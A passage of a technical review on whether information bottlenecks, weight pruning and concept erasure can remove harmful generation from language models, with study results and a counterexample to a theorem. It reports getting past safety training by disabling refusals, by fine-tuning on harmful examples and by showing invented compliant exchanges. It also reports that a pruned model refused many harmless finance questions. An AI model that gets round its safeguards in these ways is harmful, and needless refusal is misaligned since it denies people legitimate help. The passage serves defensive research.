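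Later layers can also restore information that a constraint removed, which is probably one reason Safety Bottleneck Regularization failed two layers below the output. If the channel works one token at a time, information can also build up through the generated text, so one new bit per token can become 500 bits over a 500-token answer. A channel has no effect on the layers before it, so anyone with the weights may still find forgotten information in those layers' hidden states.

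Bypass paths defeat a bottleneck only if it is meant to remove information. A control channel such as Safe Transformer's can still work with bypass paths present, because it only has to add a signal.

### Evidence that harmful generation is separable

The best evidence that harm and ability can be separated inside a language model comes from an experiment without a bottleneck. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for individual weights that a model needs for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and pruned them by setting them to zero. Their procedure had four steps.

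1. They disabled the refusals of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench.
2. For every weight w, they calculated w · ∂L/∂w, where L is the model's prediction error on those answers. A strongly negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful answers less likely.
3. They calculated the same product on 412 harmless Alpaca examples, ignored its sign, and exempted the weights with the largest values.
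4. They set the highest-ranked remaining weights to zero. These made up about 0.0005–0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

A pruned model might just refuse more often. To rule this out, the group also disabled the model's refusals and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to specific, usable ones. The table shows the largest reduction in the harm score for a loss of at most 5 or 10 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

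| Model | Harm score before pruning | Reduction, up to 5 points lost | Reduction, up to 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 91% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 12% | 40% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after example answers | 0.60 | 39% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 0.64 | 83% | 94% |

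These results are best cases, because the group picked the best pruning level using the same validation requests. On 150 requests from another benchmark, the same combined attack still produced harm scores of 0.35 for the pruned Llama, down from 0.67, and 0.46 for the larger Qwen model, but only 0.13 for the smaller one.

The controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and removing the next-ranked weights reduced harm less. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. However, the method couldn't isolate every ability. When it was used to target factual knowledge instead, harmful generation and factual knowledge declined at roughly the same rate.

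Harm could be separated from ability mostly in models with safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed little separation. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages, the separation became clear once training used comparisons between better and worse answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that such training concentrates harmful generation in fewer weights, but they acknowledge that a controlled experiment is needed to distinguish its effect from that of additional training in general. Model size also mattered. They could not separate harm from ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and doing so in the 7-billion-parameter model had significant drawbacks.

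The side effects were largest near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance and investment, up from 2%, and labelled 32% of harmless prompts as harmful, also up from 2%. The Qwen models seldom refused the financial questions but often apologised before answering. General tests such as TriviaQA would not detect this kind of damage.

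The harmful knowledge also stayed in the models. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought back much of the harmful output, although some of the new answers imitated the form of a harmful answer without its useful details. After being shown 16 invented exchanges in which an assistant had complied, the pruned Llama had a harm score of 0.25, about the same as the unpruned model's 0.22.

These results are encouraging for safety but less so for information bottlenecks. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so they had kept the safety signal. They had also kept the facts, but had partly lost the ability to turn them into a harmful answer. No limit on information about S would have singled out that ability for removal.

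A single narrow layer also looks less promising because the weights behind harmful generation seem to be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal by pruning within only five to seven consecutive layers, but pruning within a quarter of Llama's layers had little effect on harmful generation. Matching the effect of pruning across all layers took half of them in Llama and more than half in the two Qwen models.

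*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for whole directions in weight space and activation space and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Directions that strongly affected safety also strongly affected usefulness, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. The two findings are compatible because a scattered set of individual weights may not line up with any direction a linear method could isolate. A bottleneck that discards a few directions at one layer is closer to the second case, where the result was negative.

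### Limits on concept erasure

Researchers have studied the same problem as concept erasure, the removal of an attribute such as gender or religion from a representation. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much of the original representation X can survive if the erased version Z contains nothing about a concept A. Their answer is

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

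This is the limit derived above, with the whole representation as the target. The result assumes that the erasure function receives only X, that there are finitely many possible representations, and that no representation occurs in more than one concept group.

Suppose one group contains x₁ and x₂, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other contains x₃ and x₄, with the same probabilities. Mapping x₁ and x₃ to one code and x₂ and x₄ to another hides the group and reaches the limit. Chowdhury and colleagues treat such matching probabilities as essential. If x₃ and x₄ each have a probability of 50%, their method still hides the group but falls short of the limit.

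A code with more values can nevertheless reach it. Let there be three codes, a, b and c, which should occur 50%, 20% and 30% of the time in both groups:

- x₁ becomes a five times out of seven and b otherwise.
- x₂ always becomes c.
- x₃ always becomes a.
- x₄ becomes b 40% of the time and c otherwise.

The code now contains no information about the group, but anyone who knows the group can use the code to work out the original representation. Unequal probabilities are therefore not a fundamental obstacle. But information about X may not help with a particular task. For example, the bit for typical requests preserved all of the 0.47 bits allowed, yet contained no information about the topic.

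*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim. It measures distortion by the average squared distance between the original and edited representations. Its theorem states that if a representation v contains any information about a concept, every edited version r(v) that is independent of the concept has more distortion than replacing v with its average. That replacement preserves nothing, so perfect erasure would always destroy everything useful.

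The theorem is false as stated. Let v = (U, S), where U and S are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Keeping U and setting S to zero makes the result independent of S with a distortion of 1, while replacing both with their averages gives a distortion of 2. The proof wrongly treats r(v) as constant once the concept is known. Independence means only that r(v) has the same *distribution* for every value of the concept, and U still varies.

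Yang, Chen and colleagues also present evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem. In their tests, the boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts was nonlinear, and models trained with two common methods of editing representations remained vulnerable to unfamiliar jailbreaks. These results are a good reason to doubt simple linear edits, but they don't rule out nonlinear erasure.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* gives conditions under which it succeeds. Suppose an unknown one-to-one function combines a concept C and all other content U into X, and that C and U are independent. An encoder produces Z from X, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and the concept label. If Z is independent of C and the reconstruction is perfect, then

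I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U)

The code Z has lost only the concept C. Training approximates this by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between Z and C, measured with HSIC, as in PINT. The guarantee applies to the ideal solution, which training on a finite sample may not reach. In a simulation, a slight dependence between U and C caused only a slight loss.

Nonlinearity therefore makes erasure harder to learn and to check, while dependence makes a loss unavoidable. Better representations may reduce how much useful information is lost in practice. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that its nonlinear method preserved more useful information in representations from more capable models, which separated concepts better. This fits the pruning results for larger models, but gender and religion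 are easier to label than harm, which depends on what someone intends to do with an answer.

### The earlier case of image classifiers

Computer vision researchers have had a similar debate about bottlenecks. An adversarial example is an image whose pixels have been changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Alemi and colleagues reported that their variational bottleneck made classifiers of handwritten digits harder to fool, and then tried it on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. Later work reported that a related bottleneck could outperform adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples.

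Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Against a simple one-step attack, the bottleneck again seemed to help. But some models had accuracy above 10% even when the attack could change pixels enough to turn every image solid grey. No classifier should do better than random guessing among ten digits under those conditions, so the gradients must have been a poor guide to changing the pixels.

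When the group restarted a multi-step attack from more random points, the bottleneck models' accuracy on altered digits fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a combination of strong attacks. Ordinary classifiers scored zero, and bottleneck models' results varied widely between training runs. The best scored 15.8%, although accuracy on unaltered images was above 90%. The bottleneck may have provided some protection, but much less than earlier tests had suggested.

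A toy problem from the same paper shows another weakness. The sign of one feature always gives the correct label, and its values range up to 10 in either direction. A second feature matches the label 90% of the time but never exceeds 1. The optimum of the bottleneck objective is a one-bit code that uses only the first feature, which is safe here because that feature is much harder for an attacker to reverse. Training did not find this code. The trained bottleneck used both features, and shifting the second by 1 was enough to cause errors.

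*IB-RAR* (2023) found that adding a bottleneck objective improved adversarial training, and *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) reported greater robustness from a more accurate bound on mutual information. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) argues that a bottleneck near the input should protect much less than a deep one, because early layers have not yet separated relevant features from redundant ones. Teo and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-2, but for a different kind of attack.
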